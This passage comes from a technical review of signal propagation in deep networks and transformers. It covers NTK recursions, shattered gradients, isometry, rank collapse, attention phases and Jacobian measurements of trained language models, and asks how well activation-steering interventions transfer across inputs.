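Researchers have studied the same factor mainly through the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The NTK of two inputs is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights, one gradient for each input. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other, which makes it a measure of transfer for weight changes. Xiao and colleagues write its recursion as

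Θₗ₊₁ = Kₗ₊₁ + χ(cₗ)Θₗ

where K is the covariance of the two inputs' pre-activations. K accounts for the weights of the newest layer, and the second term carries up the contributions of all earlier layers.

*Order and Chaos* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2019) unrolls the NTK into a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the similarity of the inputs at that layer times the product of χ(c) over all later layers. This makes sense because a change to one layer's weights changes that layer's output, and that change then passes through the later layers like an added vector. When all layers contribute equally, the normalized NTK is the overlap averaged over every layer where the change can enter. The average of (k/L)³ is 1/4, the limit Xiao and colleagues found for critical ReLU networks. For smooth activation functions they found 1/3, the average of (k/L)².

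Jacot and colleagues proved that, as depth grows, the normalized NTK approaches 1 for every pair of inputs in the ordered phase, and approaches 0 in the chaotic phase for any two inputs that are neither identical nor opposite. The ordered limit is 1 rather than a lower value like the 0.14 above because contributions from early layers fade, and the last layers, where the inputs have already merged, dominate the sum. The proof covers twice-differentiable activation functions. A separate theorem shows that ReLU with any bias is ordered, though its NTK approaches the limit more slowly.

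The placement of normalization can matter as much as the weight variance, because normalization can change a network's phase. Jacot and colleagues showed that, at infinite width, layer normalization after the nonlinearity has the same effect as shifting and rescaling the activation function, which moves a ReLU network from order to chaos when the bias is small. Layer normalization before the nonlinearity has no effect on inputs of standard length.

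An experiment accompanying the NTK results tests transfer between inputs, but for training steps rather than added vectors. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network learned its training images perfectly but classified new images with about 10% accuracy, or chance for ten classes, so what it learned on one image was no use for another. In the ordered phase, networks became harder to train with depth, but those that did train could generalize. The depth at which generalization failed followed −1/ln(χ(c*)/χ(1)), the same scale on which the overlap decays in the chaotic phase. This supports using the factor χ(c*)/χ(1) to predict whether a small change carries over between inputs, at least in networks close to their random starting point.

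### Adding residual connections

In a random residual network, the dot products carried by the stream and by the block add, just as the squared lengths do. If a is the variance scale of the block's output weights, each block multiplies the overlap by

(1 + aχ(c)) / (1 + aχ(1))

For ReLU with χ(1) = 1, a = 0.1 and c held at 0.5, the factor is 0.97 and the overlap after 32 blocks is 0.37. Without holding c fixed, it would rise to about 0.71 over those blocks, and the overlap would be 0.43. In a plain critical ReLU network, the overlap after 32 layers would be less than 0.01.

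The improvement comes from each block changing its input less. Xiao and colleagues analysed a residual ReLU network as a continuous process, with depth measured by the accumulated strength of the blocks, so a block with a = 0.1 counts as roughly a tenth of a layer. By this measure, 32 blocks amount to about three plain layers, which have an overlap of 0.35. At large depth, the normalized NTK is also the same as in a plain network, 1/4. Adding layer normalization to the residual network stopped its gradients from growing exponentially but left that value unchanged.

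### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) noticed the loss of agreement by plotting gradients in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built random networks with one input and one output, with 200 ReLU neurons per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from input to input, like a random walk. With 24 layers that subtract the mean, it looked like white noise, so even neighbouring inputs had unrelated gradients. The gradient of a 50-layer residual network was between the two.

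Their analysis assumes that, for a typical pair of inputs, each input activates half the neurons in every layer and a quarter of the neurons are active for both. This is the overlap expected if an independent coin flip decided whether each neuron was active for each input, and it corresponds to c = 0 at every layer. Half of one input's active neurons are then active for the other, so the correlation between gradients halves with each plain layer. The residual formula reproduces their other results. With a = 1 and c = 0, the factor is (1 + 1/2)/(1 + 1), or 3/4. Batch normalization, which gives each neuron mean zero and unit variance over a batch of inputs, makes a block's share of the stream shrink with depth, so the correlation decays more slowly, as a power law. β is a constant that scales down each block's output.

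| Random ReLU network | Correlation between gradients after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1/2)ᴸ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no normalization | (3/4)ᴸ | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | falls roughly as 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | falls roughly as 1/√L at large depth | 0.7 |
| Skip connection, with a share of 1/L for each layer's own output | approaches 1/√e | 0.61 |

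In the last case the correlation persists at any depth, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that each layer's contribution becomes trivial as the network gets deeper.

The halving in plain networks appears to conflict with the power law for critical ReLU networks because the halving assumes that c stays at zero. Without normalization, ReLU makes the inputs more alike at each layer, so the shared fraction of active neurons rises from one half towards 1. Even for a pair that starts at c = 0, the overlap after ten layers is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 if c stays at zero. Balduzzi and colleagues' simulations show this rise in shared activity, but with batch normalization it stayed at a quarter. The assumption therefore fits networks that normalize, not the plain network for which the theorem is stated. The shifted ReLU in the earlier table also drives c to zero, and its overlap eventually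 halves at each layer.

The decay also appeared with real images. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the effective rank of a batch of gradients, relative to that of random noise, in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10. As depth increased, the gradients came to resemble noise much faster in networks without skip connections than in networks with them. To test whether this harms training, they initialized networks so that pairs of ReLU neurons cancel each other's nonlinearity. Such a network is linear at first, so its gradients are the same for every input, and becomes nonlinear during training. At 198 layers, ordinary ReLU networks were less accurate than a linear model, which reached 40%, while networks with this initialization did about as well as residual networks.

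These results describe networks at initialization. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but left the effect of training as an open question, so we can't apply the decay rates directly to a trained language model.

### Why isometry is not the right condition

Dynamical isometry fixes the gain at about 1 but doesn't stop a response from reversing between inputs. If the Jacobian is the identity at input A and a half-turn at input B, then a perturbation v gives J(A)v = v and J(B)v = −v. All singular values of both matrices are 1, yet v has opposite effects on the two inputs.

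A random network can behave similarly, for example one with orthogonal weights and the absolute value as its activation function. Every slope is 1 or −1, so the Jacobian is orthogonal at every input and isometry holds exactly. The overlap factor is (2/π) arcsin c, because neurons whose slopes have opposite signs now subtract from the dot product. For inputs with a starting correlation of 0.5, the overlap is 0.33 after one layer, 0.17 after two and 0.10 after three. The overlap falls faster than in the ReLU network, which is far from isometric.

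Huang, Du and Xu (2020) reached a related conclusion for training in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization*. They proved that orthogonal and Gaussian weights give the same NTK at infinite width, so making the weights orthogonal doesn't by itself change how responses agree across inputs. An orthogonal matrix preserves the angle between two responses, and a wide random Gaussian matrix preserves it on average. In both cases, the activation function reduces that agreement. In their experiments, orthogonal weights sped up training only when the activation function was also nearly linear and the learning rate or the depth was large. Of the two usual ingredients of isometry, orthogonal weights and near-linearity, only near-linearity helps transfer, because it gives all inputs almost the same slopes.

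Transfer also does not require isometry. Suppose the Jacobian is pqᵀ on every input, for two fixed vectors p and q. It has a single nonzero singular value and maps every perturbation orthogonal to q to zero. Yet a vector v produces the response (q·v)p on every input, so its first-order effect on a fixed linear readout is the same on every input. A deep linear network with Gaussian weights also has a wide spread of singular values but the same Jacobian everywhere. Transfer depends on whether the inputs share a Jacobian, or at least the part of it that carries v to the output, and whether they do in trained models has to be measured.

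### Networks of finite width

The overlap formula gives every pair of inputs with the same starting correlation the same result. In a network of finite width, sensitivity also depends on where an input lies. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped this dependence with the exponent

λ(x) = (1/L) ln Λ₁(x)

where Λ₁(x) is the largest singular value of the Jacobian at input x. It gives the average growth per layer, over a finite number of layers, of the perturbation that the network stretches most.

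When tanh networks were trained to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, with at least 98% accuracy, the largest exponents in narrow, deep networks formed a ridge along the boundary between the classes. A small perturbation could change the class of an input on the ridge but barely changed the output for inputs far from it. Adding layers sharpened the ridge. The direction of greatest stretching ran across the ridge, and the second singular value shrank exponentially with depth, so a deep network passed on little of a perturbation except its component in that direction.

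The pattern also appeared on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in a network with 16 layers of 20 neurons. Exponents were small or negative at the centre of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. The network made more errors on images with larger exponents, and predictions from an ensemble of ten networks were less certain for those images. As small changes turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and then fell.

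For interventions, this suggests that the same perturbation will move borderline inputs much further than clear-cut ones. However, λ(x) gives only an upper limit on the gain, so a vector with little component along the most stretched direction may have little effect even on a ridge of λ(x).

As Storm and colleagues added neurons per layer, the ridges gradually disappeared and the largest singular value became the same for all inputs. They argue that a wide network can spread the inputs out in a high-dimensional space and separate them with its last layer alone. When they trained only the output weights, the error fell as width grew, but training the whole network gave a lower error. Language models are thousands of neurons wide, so finding ridges in networks 20 neurons wide doesn't establish that language models have similar ones.

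Sensitivity still varies between inputs in larger trained networks. Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, computed the largest exponents for ResNet50, an image classifier, on one image from each of 1,000 classes, and for BERT-mini, a small language model with four layers, on film reviews. The exponents varied across inputs but were mostly positive in both models, and both models expanded perturbations more strongly than their untrained versions did. BERT-mini tended to expand perturbations on reviews with many real words and was more likely to shrink them on short reviews filled out with padding tokens.

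Training can also lower the ridges. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, studied the continuous-depth limit of residual networks on two-dimensional classification tasks. They penalized exponents far from zero in the early part of the network, which flattened the ridge between the classes and made the network more robust to adversarial inputs. High sensitivity at a boundary is thus partly a result of training rather than a requirement of the task.

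The overlap formula is also less reliable at finite width, especially in the chaotic phase. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) compared real networks with NTK theory and found that the theory describes only shallow networks in the chaotic phase but remains usable at greater depth near the critical line. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) examines ReLU networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. In the limit, a single training step at a constant learning rate changes the NTK without bound in the chaotic phase but leaves it constant in the ordered phase, although experiments with longer training showed changes in the ordered phase too. Once training begins, the prediction that responses become unrelated across inputs is therefore least reliable in the chaotic phase, where the predicted transfer is lowest.

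## How does the theory apply to transformers before training?

The networks discussed so far represent each input as a single vector per layer, but a transformer has one vector per token, and its attention layers mix these vectors. A theory of random transformers therefore has to describe the angles between token vectors as well as their lengths, and how a perturbation at one position spreads to all the others.

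### What attention adds

At position s, an attention layer adds this vector to the residual stream:

W Σₜ Aₛₜ Norm(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the stream at position t and W is a product of two weight matrices. The attention weights Aₛₜ are positive and sum to 1 over t. To compute them, the layer derives a query vector from xₛ and a key vector from each xₜ, and takes their dot products as scores. It then applies softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

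A small vector u added at position t can affect position s in two ways. It changes what s receives from t, in proportion to Aₛₜ, and it changes the scores and therefore the weights. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the second effect is negligible in a wide random network. If the query and key weights are also small, all scores are close to zero and every Aₛₜ is about 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. Each position then receives about 1/n of the transformed vector. The squared lengths of these n shares add up to about 1/n of the transformed vector's squared length, so adding u at one position in a thousand has only a small effect on each of the others.

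Adding a push at every position gives each position n identical shares, which add up to the full transformed push. Steering at all tokens therefore has a different effect from steering at one token, even in a random network.

### Rank collapse

Uniform attention adds the same average vector to every token, so the tokens become more alike. The extreme case is rank collapse, where all the token vectors point in one direction and the matrix they form has rank 1. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that without residual connections, random attention layers approach this state doubly exponentially with depth. Residual connections prevent complete collapse at any finite depth, but *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) showed that the tokens can still align almost perfectly within a few layers.

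The analysis assumes uniform attention, a linear activation function and no normalization. Let c be the cosine between two tokens and a the squared strength of the attention branch relative to the residual stream. For long sequences, the formulas imply that each attention layer multiplies c/(1 − c) by 1 + a. With a = 1, tokens that start at c = 0.2 reach 0.94 after six layers and 0.999 after twelve. If a is 1/L in a network of L layers, the ratio grows by a factor of at most e, and c ends near 0.40 however deep the network is. Scaling the branches by 1/√L therefore preserves differences between tokens and keeps the length of the residual stream stable.

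Collapse hinders training because an average of identical vectors is the same whatever the attention weights are, so the gradients of the query and key weights vanish. In Noci and colleagues' formula, the squared size of these gradients is proportional to (1 − c)², where c is the correlation between tokens. At c = 0.94, it is about 0.4% of its value for uncorrelated tokens. For the same reason, an intervention in a collapsed network can't change the output by redirecting attention.

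Masks and normalization do not prevent collapse by themselves. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* reports that attention with a mask, which hides some tokens from others, still collapses on its own. *Mind the Gap* attributes collapse with depth to repeated matrix multiplication, which many architectures use.

However, rank collapse concerns tokens within one sequence, while transfer concerns two prompts. Uniform attention multiplies each prompt's average token by the same random matrix, which on average preserves the cosine between these two vectors. Suppose that tokens have a cosine of 0.5 within each prompt and 0.25 across prompts. If attention alone drives both prompts to collapse, the cosine within each prompt rises to 1, but the cosine across prompts rises only to 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Activations then no longer differ between tokens of the same prompt, but they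 still differ between prompts. So we can't infer from the degree of collapse how similar two prompts' activations are, and the response overlap depends on that similarity.

### When attention stops averaging

Larger query and key weights spread out the attention scores, so attention concentrates on fewer tokens. If the tokens are nearly orthogonal, the n scores at one position behave like independent normal variables. Softmax then weights them exactly as statistical physics weights the energy levels in the random energy model at a given temperature. Physicists have solved this model in the limit of many levels. If the standard deviation of the scores is β√(ln n), the solution has a sharp transition at β = √2, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 4.8 for 100,000.

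Below the critical β, the number of tokens that share attention grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. With 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1, about 370 tokens effectively share it. Each position receives nearly the same average, so the tokens collapse unless the residual connection carries enough of each token's own vector past the attention layer.

Above the critical β, a few tokens receive most of the attention weight, however long the sequence is. The sum of the squared attention weights averages 1 − √2/β. At twice the critical β this is one half, the same as if two tokens shared the attention equally. Different positions attend mostly to different tokens, so the differences between tokens survive. But the attention weights have low entropy, meaning they are spread unevenly, and this entropy collapse makes training unstable. To avoid the collapse, Alekseev (2026), in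 *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, left the query and key weights out of an experiment that scaled up the other weights.

A phase diagram for random attention therefore has two axes, the spread of the scores and the strength of the residual connection. Training should go smoothly where the spread is below the transition and the residual connection is strong enough to prevent rank collapse. The two axes interact because similar tokens get similar scores, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If tokens have cosine similarity c, the effective standard deviation of the scores is the original multiplied by √(1 − c). At c = 0.9, a standard deviation of 4 is effectively 1.3, which is well inside the averaging phase, so partial collapse promotes further collapse.

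The transition also changes how interventions spread. When attention is uniform, an intervention at position t reaches every position equally on every prompt. When attention is concentrated, the intervention reaches position s almost entirely or hardly at all, depending on whether s attends to t, and that can differ between prompts.

### Two exponents instead of one

Cowsik and colleagues include the MLP and normalization, and describe a whole layer by two numbers, the squared length of a token and the dot product between two tokens. Two numbers suffice if every token has the same length and every pair has the same angle, a condition they call permutation symmetry. They also assume that no single token dominates the softmax, so their formulas apply below the transition. In simulated transformers with 16 layers, 256 tokens and a width of 64, the lengths and angles closely matched the predictions.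 Tokens that started in two distinct groups lost this grouping with depth, which suggests that the symmetric state is stable.

Attention pulls tokens together, while a tanh MLP with large enough weights pushes them apart. When the squared strength of both branches is 1/8, the two effects balance at a weight standard deviation of about 2. Below that value, in the ordered phase, the tokens collapse onto a line, while above it, in the chaotic phase, they settle at equal, nonzero angles to each other, like the corners of a regular simplex. The angle exponent λₐ measures how fast 1 − c grows or shrinks per layer when the tokens are nearly aligned. It is negative in the ordered phase and positive in the chaotic phase. At λₐ = 0, 1 − c shrinks only as 1/L, so differences between tokens last through many more layers.

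A second exponent, λ_g, describes how fast the squared Jacobian, averaged over directions, grows per layer. The squared length of gradients grows at the same rate. In a plain network, χ determines both how fast inputs separate and how fast gradients grow, so the two exponents change sign together. In a transformer, they change sign at different weight variances. This gives four phases, one for each combination of tokens merging or separating and gradients vanishing or exploding.

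The derivation of λ_g explains why the two exponents differ. Near collapse, changes common to all positions grow more per layer than changes that differ between positions, because attention preserves the common changes and averages away the differences. In a deep network the common changes therefore dominate λ_g, whereas λₐ depends on differences between tokens. Gradients become stable at a smaller weight variance than angles do. Between these two variances, tokens merge while a change shared by all positions grows exponentially.

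To test whether the exponents predict training, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers to classify food photographs into 101 categories, varying the branch strength and the weight variance. The transformers reached the lowest test loss only when both exponents were close to zero. The larger of |λₐ| and |λ_g|, after weighting, closely predicted the final loss up to the level of random guessing. The team fitted the weighting factors and an offset to these same losses, so the theory provided the right variables but not the size of their effect.

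Language models usually have causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This breaks permutation symmetry, so Cowsik and colleagues computed the exponents numerically for this case. Both exponents tended to increase, and the boundaries moved to smaller weights and weaker branches but stayed in the same order. In *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues derived formulas for the size of signals and gradients through a complete transformer language model. They used these formulas to design an initialization that keeps both signals and gradients at a constant scale, which allowed them to train models with 1,000 layers.

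### Why a growing perturbation can matter less

Current transformers mostly normalize the stream before each attention layer and each MLP, an arrangement known as pre-LN. For a stream x of width d and a small addition u,

Norm(x + u) − Norm(x) ≈ (√d / |x|) × (u − (x·u) x / |x|²)

The bracketed term is u without its component along x, and the factor in front divides it by the length of the stream. The effect on the next layer therefore depends on the relative size |u| / |x|. If a perturbation doubles in length while the stream's length quadruples, its absolute gain is 2, but its relative size halves. The final normalization before the unembedding reduces the effect on the logits in the same way.

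### The averaged partial Jacobian norm

Alekseev calculated how fast a perturbation grows in a pre-LN transformer using the averaged partial Jacobian norm (APJN). The APJN is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian between two layers, divided by the number of rows and averaged over random weights. It equals the average squared gain of a perturbation in a random direction at a random position, counting the response at all positions.

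His derivation assumes permutation symmetry, a wide network with normally distributed activations, uniform attention and no causal mask. The simplest version also ignores correlations between the responses at different positions. Attention then adds almost nothing to the response to a push at one position, and each MLP layer multiplies the squared response by

1 + M/q

where M is the mean square that an MLP layer adds to the stream and q is the stream's mean square. Since each block, a pair of one attention layer and one MLP layer, adds a roughly constant amount, q grows in proportion to the block number b. The product of these factors is a power law:

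APJN ∝ b^ζ, with ζ = M / (M + A)

where A is the mean square that an attention layer adds once the tokens have aligned. For the vision transformer that Alekseev studied, the standard initialization makes M twice A, so ζ is 2/3.

As long as attention adds anything to the stream, ζ is below 1. The squared length of the perturbation then grows more slowly than that of the stream, so the perturbation's length relative to the stream's shrinks as b^((ζ − 1)/2), or b^(−1/6) for these weights. This happens because attention lengthens the stream by adding what all tokens have in common, and a perturbation at a single position contributes almost nothing to that.

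Some recent transformers replace normalization with a function applied to each coordinate separately, such as tanh(kh) or erf(kh), where k is a trainable scale. The stream still grows the same way, but the function's mean squared slope falls only as 1/√q instead of 1/q. As in Yang and Schoenholz's tanh residual networks, perturbations then grow as a stretched exponential, which is faster than any power law but slower than an ordinary exponential. The APJN is roughly e^√(b/λ), where λ depends on the weights and k.

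Alekseev compared the formulas with randomly initialized vision transformers, mostly of 128 blocks. The formulas closely matched measurements on artificial inputs that met the symmetry assumption. For CIFAR-100 images, which violate the assumption, the predicted APJN from the middle and deep blocks to the output was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value. The theory was less accurate when attention weights were large. It also mispredicted the overall growth from the input in pre-LN models because the first few blocks didn't follow it, so Alekseev measured forward growth from block 8. Activation interventions are usually applied in the middle layers, where the theory fits better.

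The APJN also varied less from image to image in deeper blocks. So the gain for a random direction in a randomly initialized transformer is nearly the same on every input, as it is in a wide fully connected network.

In short training runs, models with erf failed to train beyond a certain depth, and this limit was deeper when k was smaller. Pre-LN models trained at every depth tested. These results agree with the predicted growth of gradients. But even models with matching gradient growth learned at different speeds, so the APJN does not determine how training goes. Alekseev ran each setting only once, which is enough to show large instabilities but not small differences.

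### One position or all of them

Alekseev's full recurrences include the correlation between responses at different positions. He starts this correlation at zero, which suits a push at one position. Starting it at its maximum describes an identical push at every position, as when steering adds the same vector to all tokens. He doesn't work out this case, but it follows from the same equations. In this case, attention passes on the whole push, so each block multiplies the squared response by about 1 + (M + A)/q once the tokens have aligned. Since q grows by the same factor, the relative size of the push stays constant.

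The table gives the values of the limiting formulas for a push added at block 16 of a 128-block network with the standard initialization. The erf network has k = 1.

| Network and push | Growth in length of the push | Growth in length of the stream | Change in relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, one position | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| Pre-LN, every position | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| erf, one position | about 6 | 2.8 | about 2.1 |

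Most language models are shallower than this. In a 32-block pre-LN transformer at initialization, an intervention at one position in block 16 grows by a factor of 1.26 by the top of the network and keeps 89% of its relative size. A random pre-LN transformer therefore doesn't amplify or damp a typical intervention by much.

It also changes the direction of the response only slightly. Suppose two prompts receive the same push at the same position, where their activations are an angle θ apart. In each MLP, a fraction θ/180° of the neurons active for one prompt is inactive for the other. Combined with the growth of the stream, this makes the overlap between the two responses fall as b^(−ζθ/180°). For prompts 60° apart, the overlap at the top of the 32-block network is about 0.86, and a random linear readout has an 83% chance of changing in the same direction on both. In a plain critical ReLU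 network, the overlap was down to 0.27 after only four layers.

By this calculation, steering should transfer fairly well in a random transformer, and better when the push is added late than when it is added early. The estimate assumes uniform attention, which is the same for every prompt. If attention were concentrated, how the push spreads between positions would depend on the prompt. With a causal mask, the spread would depend on where in the prompt the push is added.

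### Chosen directions and trained weights

Like χ, the APJN is an average over directions, so it gives little information about any particular one. If a stack of layers lengthens a single direction tenfold in a stream of width 4,096, that direction adds only 100/4,096, or about 0.02, to the APJN. The average is adequate only for a vector chosen independently of the weights.

Steering vectors do not meet that condition, because experimenters build them from the model's own activations, and training has adapted the later layers to those activations. A vector that separates honest from dishonest answers may lie in a direction that later layers amplify, or in one that has no effect on them. The formulas also assume that each layer's weights are independent of the others, so that the layers' contributions to the squared length add. In a trained network, one layer's output can cancel or reinforce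 an earlier layer's, and then the squared lengths no longer add. The random transformer thus provides a baseline of mild changes in gain and high overlap. Large departures from it in a language model would have to come from training, the choice of direction, or attention that is far from uniform.

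## Do trained language models keep the properties the theory describes?

Comparing a transformer's Jacobians before and after training is the most direct way to measure how far training moves it from the mild gains and high response overlap of the random baseline.

### Layer Jacobians before and after training

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) made this comparison in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* for OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published weights from several stages of training. They used the random starting weights, the weights after 471,000 training steps, and the weights at the end of pretraining, after 1.41 million steps. They also studied the finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran each model on 1,000 text samples from Wikipedia, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and computed the exact Jacobian of every layer at those points.

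They passed each token's vector through the layer alone, without the surrounding text. Each token can then attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. The resulting Jacobians describe how a layer responds to a change in a token's own vector, but leave out changes from other positions and changes in the attention weights.

The condition number of a Jacobian is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, so it is 1 for an isometry. In Llama, the median over the samples was around a million in the first five layers, between a hundred and a thousand in the next fifteen, and between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve. Most of this pattern comes from the smallest singular values, because layers at both ends of the stack shrink some directions almost to zero, while the largest singular value is fairly steady from the middle layers onward. A layer can therefore have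 a huge condition number and still leave most directions nearly unchanged.

Fernando and Guitchounts also compared the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. Their measure, self-alignment, is 1 if the two sets span the same space, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if the sets are unrelated in a stream of width 4,096.

| Model | Self-alignment, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Effective rank of the whole stack |
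|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

In the early layers of Llama and Gemma, the perturbations that produce the strongest responses come out in directions almost unrelated to their original ones. Fernando and Guitchounts describe these layers as mainly rotating their input, though the layers also change its length. The late layers are closer to symmetric because the residual connection dominates them. When the researchers subtracted the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, the self-alignment of what remained was below about 0.2 in every layer of Llama. Late layers in random pre-LN transformers also tend to be closer to symmetric, since the residual stream grows with depth there too. The symmetry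 of late layers therefore comes mostly from the architecture, while much of the rotation in early and middle layers comes from training.

The study found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians form complex pairs. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it doesn't turn, and a complex pair describes a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors as well as scaling them. This percentage is the study's most striking figure, but it is weaker evidence about training because a random matrix of this size with no symmetry would have about 99% of its eigenvalues in such pairs.

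Training also changed which coordinates of the residual stream a layer amplifies. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped coordinates whose activations rise and fall together, then identified coordinates linked to several groups. In untrained OLMo, a push along one of these coordinates had no unusual gain in any layer. After training, it had a larger gain than a push along a coordinate tied to a single group in 24 of the 32 layers. Llama showed this difference in 16 of 32 layers, while Gemma showed it in 4 of 42 and the reverse in 13. The differences were modest, but averaging over random weights could not have predicted them.

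### How many directions pass through the whole stack

A change to the embedding passes through all the layers, so its first-order response is the product of their Jacobians. Effective rank measures how many directions this product passes on with appreciable strength. Fernando and Guitchounts compute it from the singular values σᵢ as

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. For an intervention that applies a random push, the share pᵢ is the expected fraction of the squared response along the i-th output direction.

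In Llama, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone but 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. Almost any change to the embedding therefore affects the output mainly along about seven of 4,096 directions. Effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, so a steering vector added halfway through the model avoids the largest losses.

OLMo's value fell roughly eightfold during training, from about 326 to 42, though Fernando and Guitchounts describe the fall as two orders of magnitude. The true fall may be larger, because they kept only the 512 strongest directions while multiplying the layers. This capped every stack's value at 512, which matters much more for the untrained model than for the trained one.

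Part of this concentration comes from non-normality. A matrix is normal if its eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, and the sizes of its eigenvalues then equal its singular values. In a non-normal matrix, some gains can be far larger than any eigenvalue. Take

A = (0.9, 10; 0, 0.9)

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, which suggests that A shrinks everything by a tenth. Yet it sends (0, 1) to (10, 0.9), a tenfold increase in length.

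Every square matrix can be written in a Schur form, using perpendicular axes that make all entries below the diagonal zero. The eigenvalues are on the diagonal, and the entries above it are the non-normal part, which is the 10 in this example. Fernando and Guitchounts put each layer's Jacobian in this form, rescaled only the non-normal part, and multiplied the Jacobians together again. In one control experiment, they replaced the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size. In another, they kept it but chose new random axes.

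| Effective rank of the whole stack | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-normal part doubled | 2.5 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Unchanged | 7.1 | 56 | 5.9 |
| Non-normal part removed | 45 | 314 | 39 |
| Non-normal part replaced by random numbers | 216 | 349 | not tested |
| Random axes | 17 | 305 | not tested |

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in every trained model but hardly changed it in untrained OLMo. Replacing that part with random numbers of the same size also raised the effective rank, so the concentration depends on the structure that training gave the non-normal part. The eigenvalues and their axes also account for much of the concentration, since Llama's stack still concentrates responses in about 45 of 4,096 directions without any non-normality. The researchers altered only the matrices and did not run the altered models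 on text.

### Why an averaged stack cannot show transfer

For transfer, it matters whether different inputs share the surviving directions. Fernando and Guitchounts state that they averaged the Jacobians in the Schur experiment's stacks over the 1,000 samples. They don't say outright that the product behind the main figures also uses averages, but it very probably does, because the two calculations give nearly the same value for Llama (7.1 and 6.7).

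The average of several Jacobians can have a low effective rank even when none of them does individually. Suppose the Jacobian on input A passes two directions unchanged, while the Jacobian on input B passes the first unchanged and reverses the second. Each has an effective rank of 2, but their average has an effective rank of 1 because the second direction cancels. The average can also have a much higher effective rank than any single Jacobian, if each input passes only one direction and that direction differs between inputs. Llama's value of about seven could therefore mean that every input passes perturbations along the same few directions, or that each input passes many directions and all but a few cancel in the average.

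Multiplying the layers' average gains can also give the wrong total gain. If two layers have gains of 2 and 0.5 on input A but 0.5 and 2 on input B, the total gain is 1 on both inputs. But the average gain is 1.25 at each layer, and the product of those averages is about 1.56.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what averaging preserves when each Jacobian covers all the layers from the intervention to the output. The length of the average response to a vector v equals the average length of the individual responses multiplied by a coherence between 0 and 1. One part of this coherence, called context coherence, measures how well the responses agree across contexts and is closely related to response overlap. If all responses have the same length and a coherence of 0.1, the average cosine between two of them is only about 0.01. An average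 response of length 1 could therefore come from responses of length 1 that all point in the same direction, or from responses of length 10 whose directions are almost unrelated.

In four open language models, Ostrow and colleagues compared the 100 largest singular values of individual Jacobians, from the middle layer to the output, with those of the average Jacobian, and found that they differed sharply. The average Jacobian's leading directions still produced more coherent responses on new text than random directions did, so different contexts share at least some directions in trained models.

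A small experiment by the same team suggests that training may favour such sharing. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences in which a key in one token could reverse the meaning of the next. For a hidden state that was reversed half the time, an ideal predictor's responses cancel across contexts, giving a coherence of zero. The transformers' coherence was much higher for such states, but lower than ideal for states whose meaning was stable.

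An intervention might not transfer even if all inputs shared the same seven output directions. Two unrelated responses in a seven-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.38 in magnitude, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Transfer also requires that the same push produce the same response, with the same sign, on different inputs.

There is some evidence that the concentration also occurs on individual inputs. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a 2025 study by James Golden, who froze the nonlinear parts of Llama 3.2 3B at the values they took for a given input, which turns the network into a linear map. The stable rank of the map through the layers, another measure of concentration, was only 1 to 3. But freezing those parts leaves out how a perturbation would change them, and a low rank on each input doesn't show that the directions are the same across inputs.

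### Is a trained model still close to isometry?

Evidence on whether dynamical isometry survives training appears contradictory. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, designed a transformer to start with exact isometry. They removed normalization and multiplied each layer's contribution by a learned number α:

x′ = x + αF(x)

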